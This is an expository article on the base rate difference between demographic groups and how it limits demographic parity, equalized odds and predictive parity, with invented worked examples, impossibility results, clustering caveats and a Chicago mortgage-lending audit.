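# Base rate difference between demographic groups, and how it changes what a part of a dataset does to parity

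## Groups, labels, parity and the base rate difference

The base rate difference is the gap between two demographic groups in how often a dataset records a positive outcome for their members. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people alike. Court records from Broward County, Florida, supply a real case. In these data, as Chouldechova reported in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Each percentage is a base rate, and the difference is 12 percentage points. ("Positive" is a technical word here. It marks the outcome under prediction, welcome or not.)

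People who build and test models often work with parts of a dataset, such as one hospital's patients, one state's residents, or a cluster of similar records. Two parts can have the same size and the same number of positive outcomes but very different gaps between the groups' base rates. A single figure for the whole dataset can hide these differences.

### Records, labels and groups

A dataset of this kind is a table with one row, or record, per person. Most columns hold features, such as age, education or income. One column holds the label, Y, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Y is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the positive class as "the class you are testing for", so a tumour counts as positive in a cancer model, and reoffending counts as positive in Chouldechova's data. The recorded label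 may not be the true one, which is a separate problem.

A classifier is a model that takes a person's features and returns a prediction, written Ŷ, which is again 1 or 0. Engineers fit the classifier on a training set and check it on a test set of records they kept out of training. Some projects also have a data pool of further records that the engineers could add to the training set. Hasan and Pradhan (2024), in *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, mention historical archives and newly arriving operational data as typical pools.

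The sensitive attribute, S, is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, such as sex or race. S=0 marks the protected group, which a fairness check is mainly meant to safeguard, and S=1 marks the other group. Real attributes often have more than two values. A common approach is then to compare the groups two at a time and limit the largest gap, as in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025).

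A partition divides a dataset into parts so that every record falls in exactly one part. The division can be based on something known in advance, such as state or year, or on a clustering algorithm that groups records with similar features. Hasan and Pradhan call each part "a partition", but in mathematics the word usually means the whole division.

### What parity means

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

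P(Ŷ=1 | S=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1)

The vertical bar means "among", so the left side is the share of positive predictions among people in the protected group. Subtracting the right side from the left gives the demographic parity gap. A gap of −10 points means that the protected group gets ten fewer positive predictions per hundred people than the other group.

That formula does not use labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this makes the measure practical, because reliable records of the true outcome are often missing, and explains why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, see this as a flaw. An institution could accept the qualified applicants of one group and unqualified applicants of the other, and demographic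 parity would still hold as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group.

Their own proposal, equalized odds, brings the label in:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1, Y=y), for y=1 and for y=0

With y=1, the two sides are true positive rates, the share of people with a positive label who get a positive prediction. With y=0, they are false positive rates, the same share among people with a negative label. Both rates must match across groups. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only the true positive rates to match.

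Predictive parity starts from the other end, with the people who received a positive prediction, and compares how many of them have a positive label:

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, S=0) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, S=1)

This share is the classifier's precision, or positive predictive value. Some writers also require the matching condition for negative predictions, and the textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* calls the two conditions together equal calibration.

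Two invented admissions rounds from Google's teaching material illustrate how the criteria differ. In the first, from *Fairness*, a university admits 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants. In the second, from Google's fairness glossary, the applicants are 100 Lilliputians and 100 Brobdingnagians, named after peoples in *Gulliver's Travels*. The percentages below are calculated from Google's counts.

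| | Majority | Minority | Lilliputians | Brobdingnagians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, among all applicants | 44% | 75% | 90% | 10% |
| Admitted, among all applicants | 20% | 20% | 47% | 23% |
| Admitted, among the qualified | 46% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Admitted, among the unqualified | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Qualified, among the admitted | 100% | 100% | 96% | 22% |

The first round satisfies demographic parity, and it satisfies predictive parity because everyone the university admits is qualified. It fails equalized odds because a qualified minority applicant has a much lower chance of admission than a qualified majority applicant. The second round satisfies equalized odds but fails the other two criteria, predictive parity by a very wide margin. The base rate difference comes from the top row, which describes the applicants and contains no admissions decision.

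### The difference itself, and two invented parts

A group's base rate, which some papers call its prevalence, is the share of the group whose label is positive. The base rate difference is the protected group's base rate minus the other group's:

P(Y=1 | S=0) − P(Y=1 | S=1)

Hasan and Pradhan use it in this form. It is about +31 points for Google's majority and minority applicants, with the minority as the protected group.

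The value can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, or from −100 to +100 percentage points. At 0 the two groups have positive labels equally often. Since label and group take only two values each, that amounts to statistical independence: a person's group gives no information about the label. At +1 every protected person has a positive label and nobody else does, and at −1 it is the other way round. At either extreme the label is simply group membership under another name. (Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, who ignore the sign, describe the maximum of 1 as the case where label and group code coincide. The mirror image, where the two are always opposite, gives 1 as well.)

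Now take two parts of an invented dataset, with 500 people in each.

| | Part A | Part C |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people | 100 | 250 |
| Positive labels among them | 40 (40%) | 60 (24%) |
| Other people | 400 | 250 |
| Positive labels among them | 160 (40%) | 140 (56%) |
| Positive labels in the whole part | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Base rate difference | 0 | −32 points |

The overall label rate is 40% in both parts, so it doesn't reveal the gap. Group sizes are misleading here. Part C looks balanced because it has as many protected people as others, but its base rates differ. In Part A, the others outnumber protected people four to one and have four times as many positive labels, so the two groups have the same base rate. A part's composition, meaning how many members of each group it contains with each label, determines its base rate difference.

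### Labels are not predictions

The base rate difference is calculated without a model, so part C's difference is −32 points whichever classifier is used. A demographic parity gap depends on both the classifier and the set of people it is applied to.

The parity gap and the base rate difference can differ, and either can be zero when the other is not. Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to 10 of Part A's 100 protected people and to 120 of the 400 others. The parity gap is 10% minus 30%, or −20 points, although the part's base rate difference is 0. Another classifier might give positive predictions to 75 people from each group in Part C, which is 30% of each, so the parity gap is 0 although the groups' base rates differ by 32 points. The two measures are always equal for a classifier that reproduces every label, but such classifiers are rare.

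The two formulas differ only by the hat on the Y, and people do confuse them. *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)*, a documentation page for Amazon's machine learning service SageMaker, defines its metric as the share of positive labels in one group minus the share in another, and calls a value of zero "perfect demographic parity". But demographic parity is usually defined on a model's predictions, not on the labels. AWS gives a sensible reason for checking the labels, which is that a model trained on data with a large label gap is likely to show a similar imbalance in its predictions. That is an empirical claim about training, and using one term for both gaps makes it true by definition.

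Other papers distinguish more carefully between labels and predictions. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, call the label gap "data unfairness" and the prediction gap "statistical parity gap". *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses separate symbols for positive-label prevalence and positive-prediction rate from the start.

### Signs and names

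Papers differ on the sign of the base rate difference. Hasan and Pradhan, whose DataSift method uses the difference to choose training data, subtract the S=1 rate from the S=0 rate. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, does the reverse, so with sex as the attribute it subtracts the women's base rate from the men's. It calls the result "base rate parity", although a high value means the groups are far from parity. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) also subtracts group 0's rate from group 1's, but calls the result "label base-rate difference", which is nearly the name Hasan and Pradhan use for the opposite subtraction. Zhao and Gordon take the absolute value.

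Here is Part C under each convention, with the protected group as group 0 and as AWS's second group, "facet d":

| Source | Name | Calculation | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Pradhan | base rate difference | group 0 minus group 1 | −32 points |
| *DecodingTrust* | base rate parity | group 1 minus group 0 | +32 points |
| *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* | label base-rate difference | group 1 minus group 0 | +32 points |
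| AWS | difference in proportions of labels | facet a minus facet d | +32 points |
| Zhao and Gordon | difference of base rates | absolute value | 32 points |
| Ghoukasian and Asoodeh | data unfairness | largest absolute gap | 32 points |

Readers can't rely on the group codes either. Bargh and colleagues give the protected group the code 1. In their hypothetical mortgage example, young workers are the protected group, and 200 of 2,000 paid back in time, against 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers. The protected group's rate minus the other group's is 10% minus 33%, or −23 percentage points. A reader who applied Hasan and Pradhan's formula to those codes without checking which group each one stands for would get +23.

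The meaning of the difference's sign depends on what a 1 in the label column stands for. If it stands for repaying a loan, a difference of −32 points means that the protected group has the worse repayment record. In Chouldechova's data, a 1 stands for recorded reoffending, so a difference of +12 points means that Black defendants, the protected group, have the higher rate of recorded reoffending.

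Parity gaps have the same ambiguity. Hasan and Pradhan keep the sign, so a negative gap indicates bias against the protected group, while *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the absolute difference. The absolute difference shows how large a gap is, but it makes two parts with equal gaps in opposite directions look identical.

### Ratios and covariance

Some authors compare base rates by their ratio instead of their difference. Part C's ratio is 24/56, or about 0.43. The two measures can give quite different impressions, because the same difference of −32 points could also come from base rates of 1% and 33%, with a ratio of 0.03, or from 60% and 92%, with a ratio of 0.65. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark of models that process images and text, includes a clear example for predictions. In healthcare scenarios, the model InternVL3 had an adverse outcome rate of 0.1% for Asian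 people and 0.9% for Black people, which is a gap of 0.8 points and a ninefold ratio. The "80% rule" in American law also uses a ratio. In the formal version that Hardt and colleagues describe, the threshold is a positive prediction rate for one group at or below 80% of the other's.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh divide each group's base rate by the overall label rate and measure how far the ratio is from 1. In Part C the ratios are 24/40 = 0.6 and 56/40 = 1.4, so the measure is 0.4. This measure is zero exactly when the base rate difference is zero. Otherwise, the measure and the base rate difference are each at most a constant times the other, and the constants depend on the overall label rate.

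Covariance, a standard measure of how two variables move together, takes a little algebra. Write p0 and p1 for the base rates of the groups S=0 and S=1, and q for P(S=1). The covariance of S and Y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product S×Y equals 1 only for people in the S=1 group with a positive label, so its average is q×p1. The average of S is q, and the average of Y is q×p1 + (1−q)×p0. Putting these together:

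Cov(S,Y) = q×p1 − q×[q×p1 + (1−q)×p0] = q×(1−q)×(p1 − p0)

Since 1−q is P(S=0), this is the same as

Cov(S,Y) = P(S=0) × P(S=1) × (p1 − p0)

The last factor is the base rate difference with its sign reversed. For Part C the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.08, and for Part A it is 0. The first two factors depend on the sizes of the groups. If protected people made up only 5% of Part C and the base rate difference were still −32 points, the covariance would drop to about 0.015. A small covariance can therefore come from a small base rate difference or from a small group. If both groups are present, a covariance of zero means that their base rates are equal. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) points out that zero covariance between a binary prediction and a binary sensitive attribute is likewise equivalent to statistical parity.

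Parts A and C might have similar features as well as the same size and label rate. Hasan and Pradhan warn, in discussing clusters, that parts that lie close together can have very different compositions over the sensitive attribute. Suppose an engineer can add either part to a training set, or has only one of them to test a finished classifier on. How would the effect on parity, in training or in testing, differ between Part C, with its base rate difference of −32 points, and Part A, with a difference of 0?

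## What unequal base rates do to a classifier's parity

Testing is the simpler case, because the classifier stays the same and only the people change. A classifier that makes no mistakes gives positive predictions to exactly the people with positive labels, so its demographic parity gap equals the base rate difference, which is 0 on Part A and −32 points on Part C. Shrinking the gap on Part C would require introducing mistakes.

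### When both groups have the same error rates

Real classifiers do make mistakes. A group's positive predictions come from two sources: people with a positive label whom the classifier gets right, and people with a negative label whom it gets wrong. With TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and p for the base rate, the share of group s that gets a positive prediction is

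P(Ŷ=1 | S=s) = p_s × TPR_s + (1 − p_s) × FPR_s

Equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then leaves

parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × (p0 − p1)

Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 in every group it meets. These are its results on the two invented parts:

| | Part A, protected | Part A, others | Part C, protected | Part C, others |
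|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 | 250 | 250 |
| True positives | 32 | 128 | 48 | 112 |
| False positives | 6 | 24 | 19 | 11 |
| Positive predictions | 38 (38%) | 152 (38%) | 67 (26.8%) | 123 (49.2%) |

The parity gap is 0 on Part A and −22.4 points (0.7 × −32) on Part C. People with the same label have the same chance of a positive prediction in all four columns, so the gap on Part C comes entirely from the difference in base rates between the groups.

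The factor TPR − FPR measures how strongly the predictions depend on the label. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier. So among classifiers that satisfy equalized odds, the more informative ones have larger parity gaps, up to the full base rate difference. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) presents this limit as a benefit, because enforcing equalized odds never produces a larger parity gap than the labels already have.

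Bargh and colleagues note that this product is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, and in the second case the classifier's predictions don't depend on the label. In their mortgage example, where 10% of young and 33% of experienced workers repay on time, a bank could preselect 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups. That satisfies parity and equalized odds, but it is no better than choosing at random. A more useful classifier, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, preselects 34% of the young and 43% of the experienced. The bank can bring both groups back to 30% without changing the TPR, but only by setting the FPR at 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young ones. A young applicant who will default is then two and a half times as likely to be preselected as an experienced one who will default.

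### What parity costs in errors

If the error rates differ between groups, two more terms appear in the gap:

parity gap = (p0 − p1) × (TPR1 − FPR1) + p0 × (TPR0 − TPR1) + (1 − p0) × (FPR0 − FPR1)

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) build much of the theory in *The Pokémon Theorem* on a general version of this identity. The first term comes from the base rates, and the other two come from differences in how the classifier treats people with the same label. On Part A the first term is zero, so the gap of −20 points that one classifier had there in the previous section must come entirely from unequal error rates. On Part C an informative classifier can have a gap of zero only if unequal error rates cancel the first term.

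Zhao and Gordon put a minimum on the number of mistakes this takes. Write r0 and r1 for the groups' rates of positive predictions, and Err0 and Err1 for the shares of each group that the classifier gets wrong. Then

(p0 − p1) − (r0 − r1) = (p0 − r0) − (p1 − r1)

Each bracket on the right compares a group's share of positive labels with its share of positive predictions. Every false positive pushes the second share up by one person, and every false negative pulls it down by one. The two kinds of error can cancel out, but the shares can't drift apart by more than the total number of errors, so |p_s − r_s| is at most Err_s. It follows that Err0 + Err1 is at least the size of the left-hand side. That in turn is at least the absolute base rate difference minus the absolute parity gap:

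Err0 + Err1 ≥ |p0 − p1| − |r0 − r1|

Zhao and Gordon's main theorem covers the case of exact parity, where the last term is zero. On Part C, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 32 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 16% or more.

A classifier can reach this minimum in more than one way. It could give positive predictions to 100 people in each group of Part C. Among the protected, that covers all 60 people with positive labels plus 40 with negative labels. Among the others, it misses 40 of the 140 people with positive labels. Both error rates are then 16%. The classifier could instead give positive predictions to 140 people in each group, which produces no errors among the others and 80 false positives among the protected, for error rates of 0% and 32%. The bound therefore doesn't determine which group should bear the errors.

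It also doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, as Zhao and Gordon point out. If protected people made up only 5% of Part C and had an error rate of 32%, while everyone else had an error rate of zero, the overall error rate would be 1.6%. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the problem.

A low bound does not guarantee a good classifier. The model in the table above has error rates of 12.4% and 15.6% on Part C. These sum to 28 points, while the lower bound on the sum, given the model's parity gap, is 9.6 points.

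### Precision and risk scores

Demographic parity is not the only criterion that unequal base rates disturb. Chouldechova links a group's false positive rate to its base rate p, its precision (PPV) and its false negative rate (FNR, which is 1 − TPR):

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, p × N have positive labels, and the classifier finds a share 1 − FNR of them. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each of these true positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p) × N people with negative labels gives the formula.

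If precision (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR) are the same in both groups, their false positive rates can differ only through p/(1−p), the odds of a positive label. With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, both groups in Part A have a false positive rate of 20%. In Part C the rates are 9.5% for the protected group and 38.2% for the others. Unlike under equalized odds, the parity gap can be larger than the base rate difference, because a group's rate of positive predictions is p × (1−FNR)/PPV and the multiplier (1−FNR)/PPV can exceed 1. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.1, the gap on Part C would be −48 points, 1.5 times the base rate difference.

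Chouldechova examined a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score satisfies predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the odds of reoffending are 1.04 and 0.64, so equal precision and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because Black defendants had a lower false negative rate. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at a stricter cutoff between low and high risk, which some critics preferred to the one they blamed for ProPublica's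 result.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores between 0 and 1, before anyone chooses a cutoff. They start from three conditions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group have a positive label. The two balance conditions require that people with positive labels have the same average score, m1, in both groups, and that people with negative labels have the same average score, m0, in both groups.

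A short argument shows why the three conditions clash. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p_s = p_s × m1 + (1 − p_s) × m0

and subtracting the two groups gives

p0 − p1 = (m1 − m0) × (p0 − p1)

This is the equalized-odds formula with average scores in place of rates. If the base rates differ, m1 − m0 has to be 1, which means that everyone with a positive label scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg et al. also prove that coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

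*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from Grant (2023) to show how large the effect can be, even with a rule that nobody would call rigged. In the example, professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs have a 10% chance. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and Group 2 has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The rule rates all professionals high-risk and all amateurs low-risk.

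| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| False positive rate | 53% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 1% | 53% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the same counts.) A court could equalize the error rates, but accuracy would fall from 90% to 65%. It would rate as high-risk a random two thirds of Group 1's professionals, all of Group 2's professionals and a random third of Group 2's amateurs. Both groups would then have false positive and false negative rates of about 35%. This is the highest accuracy possible under equalized odds if the court knows only each thief's group and type. Barr and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that equal error rates are impossible here "while maintaining any level of model accuracy". Still, the loss of accuracy is large, and most people would find it odd to detain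 randomly chosen amateurs because of their group.

### When the conflict is weak

If the base rates are equal, none of these results prevents a classifier from meeting all the criteria together, but it can still fail all of them, as the −20-point gap on Part A shows. Perfect prediction is also an exception to Chouldechova's and Kleinberg's results, but not to Zhao and Gordon's, because a perfect classifier violates parity on Part C. Chouldechova's identity has one more exception, which summaries tend to skip. If a classifier makes no false positives, its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups, whatever the base rates. It could find half of each group's positive labels and satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

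A more practical reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show analytically that relaxing the fairness criteria slightly leaves a large set of models that satisfy seemingly incompatible constraints. They conclude that fairness on several metrics at once is much more attainable than researchers had believed.

How much slack is enough depends on the base rate difference. For the combination of demographic parity and equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola work out the exchange rate. For a yes-or-no decision it is

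|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + odds gap) / |p0 − p1|

where both gaps are absolute and the odds gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between the groups. The inequality holds in each group, and it follows from the three-term identity above. Suppose a regulator tolerates 5 points on each gap. With base rates 12 points apart, as in the Broward County data, TPR − FPR can be as high as 0.83, which would hardly trouble any real classifier. On Part C the limit is 0.31, and the model from the table, at 0.7, is far outside it. So Bell and colleagues' optimism looks justified for small and moderate differences, and much less so for a part like C.

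An easy but crude way to get closer to parity along this line is to take the 0.8/0.1 model and give a random half of the people a negative prediction regardless of its output. TPR falls to 0.4 and FPR to 0.05, equalized odds still holds, and the gap on Part C shrinks from −22.4 to −11.2 points. But the error rate rises from 12.4% to 18.2% for the protected group and from 15.6% to 35.8% for the others.

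Matsui Smola and Smola also tested three established methods for removing group information from the features, using COMPAS records and two income datasets. Every result stayed within the limit, but most fell well short of it, so these methods lost more predictive power than the base rates required. Decision rules with a separate randomised cutoff for each group reached the limit, up to the point where any further predictive power required unequal error rates.

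Other replies change the set-up. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the final yes-or-no decisions, and who set out when such scores exist. The 2026 paper itself drops the assumption that behaviour is fixed. If people decide whether to comply with a rule partly in response to the classifier, the classifier affects the base rates, and equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold even when the groups face quite different costs. This fits behaviour such as crime or tax compliance better than a medical condition such as a tumour.

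### Simulations

The formulas describe a finished classifier. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) used synthetic data to study the effect of imposing equalized odds during training. They started from a theorem by Blum and Stangl about datasets that are missing some of the minority's positive records. If the base rates are equal, training under an equalized-odds constraint can still recover the best possible classifier for the complete data.

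The simulation violates the assumption about base rates. The minority is 20% of the population and always has a base rate of 0.5, while the majority's base rate varies between 0 and 1. These are the rates of positive outcomes under the best possible classifier. The simulation then flips 40% of the labels at random, so the recorded rates are closer together. Akpinar and colleagues deleted each positive minority record from the training data with 40% probability, then trained a logistic regression under the constraint. They repeated this 50 times at each setting, with 60,000 records split evenly between training and testing. They measured fidelity, the share of test records on which the trained model and the best possible classifier agree.

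When the base rates were equal, the constrained model recovered the best classifier. When they were 0.5 for the minority and 0.8 for the majority, average fidelity in the minority group was 0.423, so the model disagreed with the best classifier on more than half of the minority's test records, which is worse than random guessing.

The noisy labels explain this. Under 40% noise, the best classifier's true positive rate depends on the base rate. By Akpinar and colleagues' formula, it is 60% for the minority and 86% for the majority. The best classifier therefore violates equalized odds, and the constraint rules it out. Without noise, the best classifier would be perfect and would satisfy equalized odds at any base rates, so the 0.423 depends on both unequal base rates and very noisy labels. Akpinar and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to other settings, and the results varied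 more from run to run as the base rates moved apart.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) measures how much precision an institution loses by switching from its default selection to a fair one when it can select only a limited number of people. On Adult Income, a standard dataset of American census records, the loss was smaller when the difference in base rates was smaller.

The relation between base rate difference and cost is weaker across datasets. The average cost was lowest for Fitzpatrick17K, a skin-image dataset with a very small base rate difference, but it was also very low for a law-school dataset with a substantial difference. One possible reason, based on the equalized-odds formula, is that TPR − FPR is small when a model predicts poorly, which leaves little parity gap to close.

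## Why parts with similar features can have different label rates across groups

Engineers often use a clustering algorithm to divide a dataset into parts. Such an algorithm could place the invented Parts A and C next to each other, but nothing in its procedure would make their base rate differences similar.

### How clustering works

The best-known algorithm, k-means, treats each record as a point with one coordinate per feature. Engineers usually rescale the features first, so that income in dollars doesn't swamp age in years, and they choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k centres and repeats two steps. It assigns each record to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its records. It stops when the assignments no longer change. Neither step can increase the total cost, which is

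sum over all records of (distance from the record to its centre)²

The final centre of a cluster is its centroid, a list of the average values of its features.

A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as K overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Model-Based Clustering*, give the probability that a record x belongs to cloud k as

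π_k × f(x; θ_k) / Σ_l π_l × f(x; θ_l)

Here π_k is the cloud's weight and f(x; θ_k) is its density at x. A record can belong 70% to one cloud and 30% to another. To get separate parts, an engineer assigns each record to its most probable cloud.

### What a centroid leaves out

The label is usually not among the features. When it isn't, the centroids don't limit the base rate difference, because the records in a cluster could have any labels without changing its centroid.

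Including the sensitive attribute S gives the centroid one more coordinate, which records the share of each group. This coordinate differs between Part A (20% protected) and Part C (50% protected), but with ten or twenty other features it may add little to the distance between their centroids. Two clusters with the same group shares can still have different base rates.

Even if the centroid also included the label, it would not determine the base rate difference. Part C's centroid would then show that half its people are protected and that 40% of labels are positive. The base rate difference would be +80 points if all 200 positive labels belonged to protected people and −80 points if they all belonged to the others, but the centroid would be the same in both cases. It contains the averages of S and Y, but the covariance formula also needs the average of their product.

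Distance between centroids is therefore a poor guide to how a part will affect parity. Hasan and Pradhan make this objection to AutoData, an earlier data-selection method that gives a similar reward to clusters near a successful one.

### Where a difference inside a part comes from

Suppose the label in Part C is loan approval, and the engineer clustered the applicants by income, among other features. Here are two invented versions of Part C that fit all the earlier counts:

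| Loans approved | Unequal incomes | Unequal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, higher income | 44 of 50 (88%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Others, higher income | 132 of 150 (88%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Protected, lower income | 16 of 200 (8%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Others, lower income | 8 of 100 (8%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Everyone | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

In both versions, 200 of the 500 applicants have a higher income, so the centroid is the same. The base rate difference is also −32 points in both. In the unequal-incomes version, the whole difference comes from income, which the clustering averaged over. Applicants with the same income have the same chance of approval, so splitting the part by income would remove the gap. In the unequal-approval version, splitting by income would leave gaps of 50 and 20 points.

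So the first check is to compare people with the same recorded features, for example by testing whether a model predicts the label better when it is also given the person's group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports this comparison for two prediction tasks from American census data. For public health insurance, adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly all groups, and controlling for the features generally did not explain the differences in model performance between groups. For income, the improvements were smaller and the features explained more of the differences. Income is therefore closer to the unequal-incomes version, and insurance to the unequal-approval version.

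A gap that survives this check can still have several causes, and the existing columns can't separate them:

- **A relevant feature may be missing.** If lenders looked at credit scores and the dataset has none, applicants who look alike on paper may have looked quite different to the lender. The remedy is to collect the scores, at least for a sample, and see whether the gap shrinks. A smaller gap would not prove fair treatment, because past discrimination may have lowered the scores themselves.
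- **Decision makers may have treated similar people differently.** This can affect a label such as loan approval directly, since the label is somebody's decision. Researchers can test for it by submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group. Repayment records also help. If lenders set a higher bar for protected applicants, those who only just cleared it should repay more often than the others who only just cleared theirs.
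- **Someone may have recorded the outcomes differently.** If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will record more reoffending there for the same behaviour. An independent source, such as a confidential survey, can reveal this.

An accurate label can also be the wrong measure for a given purpose. In the 1994 Adult Income records, about a third of men and a tenth of women earn more than $50,000. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) treats these labels as reflecting women's lower wages and unpaid domestic work. A more careful income survey would still reflect these conditions, so someone who wants to measure skill would need a label other than income.

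### A mortgage audit in Chicago

*Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate these causes. It uses 2023 data for the Chicago area from the mortgage applications that American lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The dataset has 103,481 applications that ended in a loan or a denial, after the removal of records with missing or implausible values. Lenders denied 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of white applicants.

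Rathod and colleagues then ran k-means on four standardised features: income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and combined loan-to-value ratio (what the borrower owes on the property relative to its value). They left out interest rates because the records include them only for approved loans. They dropped another 3,957 records that lacked one of the four features, which left 99,524. They chose five clusters, which gave the best separation by a standard measure among the options with at least four. Two clusters scored highest overall, but they considered fewer than four too coarse for an audit.

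| Cluster | Applications | Average income | Average loan | Debt-to-income | Loan-to-value | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48,783 | $95,000 | $206,000 | 41.7% | 88.8% | 17% |
| 1 | 20,223 | $225,000 | $373,000 | 31.4% | 80.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 11,314 | $80,000 | $150,000 | 63.6% | 70.0% | 79% |
| 3 | 15,680 | $104,000 | $116,000 | 34.5% | 42.7% | 24% |
| 4 | 3,524 | $519,000 | $843,000 | 30.6% | 75.4% | 11% |

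Within each cluster, they divided each group's acceptance rate by that of a reference group (white, non-Hispanic or male applicants) and flagged ratios below 0.8. They skipped groups with fewer than 30 people in a cluster. Of the 45 remaining pairs of cluster and group (25 for race, 10 for ethnicity and 10 for sex), they flagged ten, all for race. The average ratio was 0.81 for race, 0.93 for ethnicity and 1.09 for sex.

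Five of the ten flagged pairs involve fewer than 100 people. The lowest ratio, 0.254, belongs to 34 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants in Cluster 2, of whom lenders approved two. At the white acceptance rate they would have approved about eight. The results for Black applicants mostly rest on much larger numbers. The last column below is calculated from the audit's figures, with denial as the positive label:

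| Cluster | Black applicants | Black denial rate | White denial rate | Acceptance ratio | Base rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,301 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 0.824 | +16.0 points |
| 2 | 2,372 | 84.9% | 76.8% | 0.651 | +8.1 points |
| 3 | 2,146 | 44.8% | 20.3% | 0.693 | +24.5 points |
| 4 | 125 | 26.4% | 10.2% | 0.820 | +16.2 points |

Cluster 0 is absent because Rathod and colleagues list only the fifteen lowest ratios. Cluster 2's ratio falls below the 0.8 threshold but Cluster 1's does not, although the gap in Cluster 1 is twice as large in percentage points. Lenders accepted so few people in Cluster 2 that a small gap produces a low ratio.

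Cluster 3 has the largest gap, and the clustering features alone might explain it. Rathod and colleagues argue that they cannot, because Black and white applicants there share a financial profile. But that profile is an average over 15,680 applications, and the two groups may differ in where they fall around it, as in the unequal-incomes version of Part C. Across the whole dataset, Black applicants' average income was 29% lower than white applicants', and some of that difference probably remains inside the clusters.

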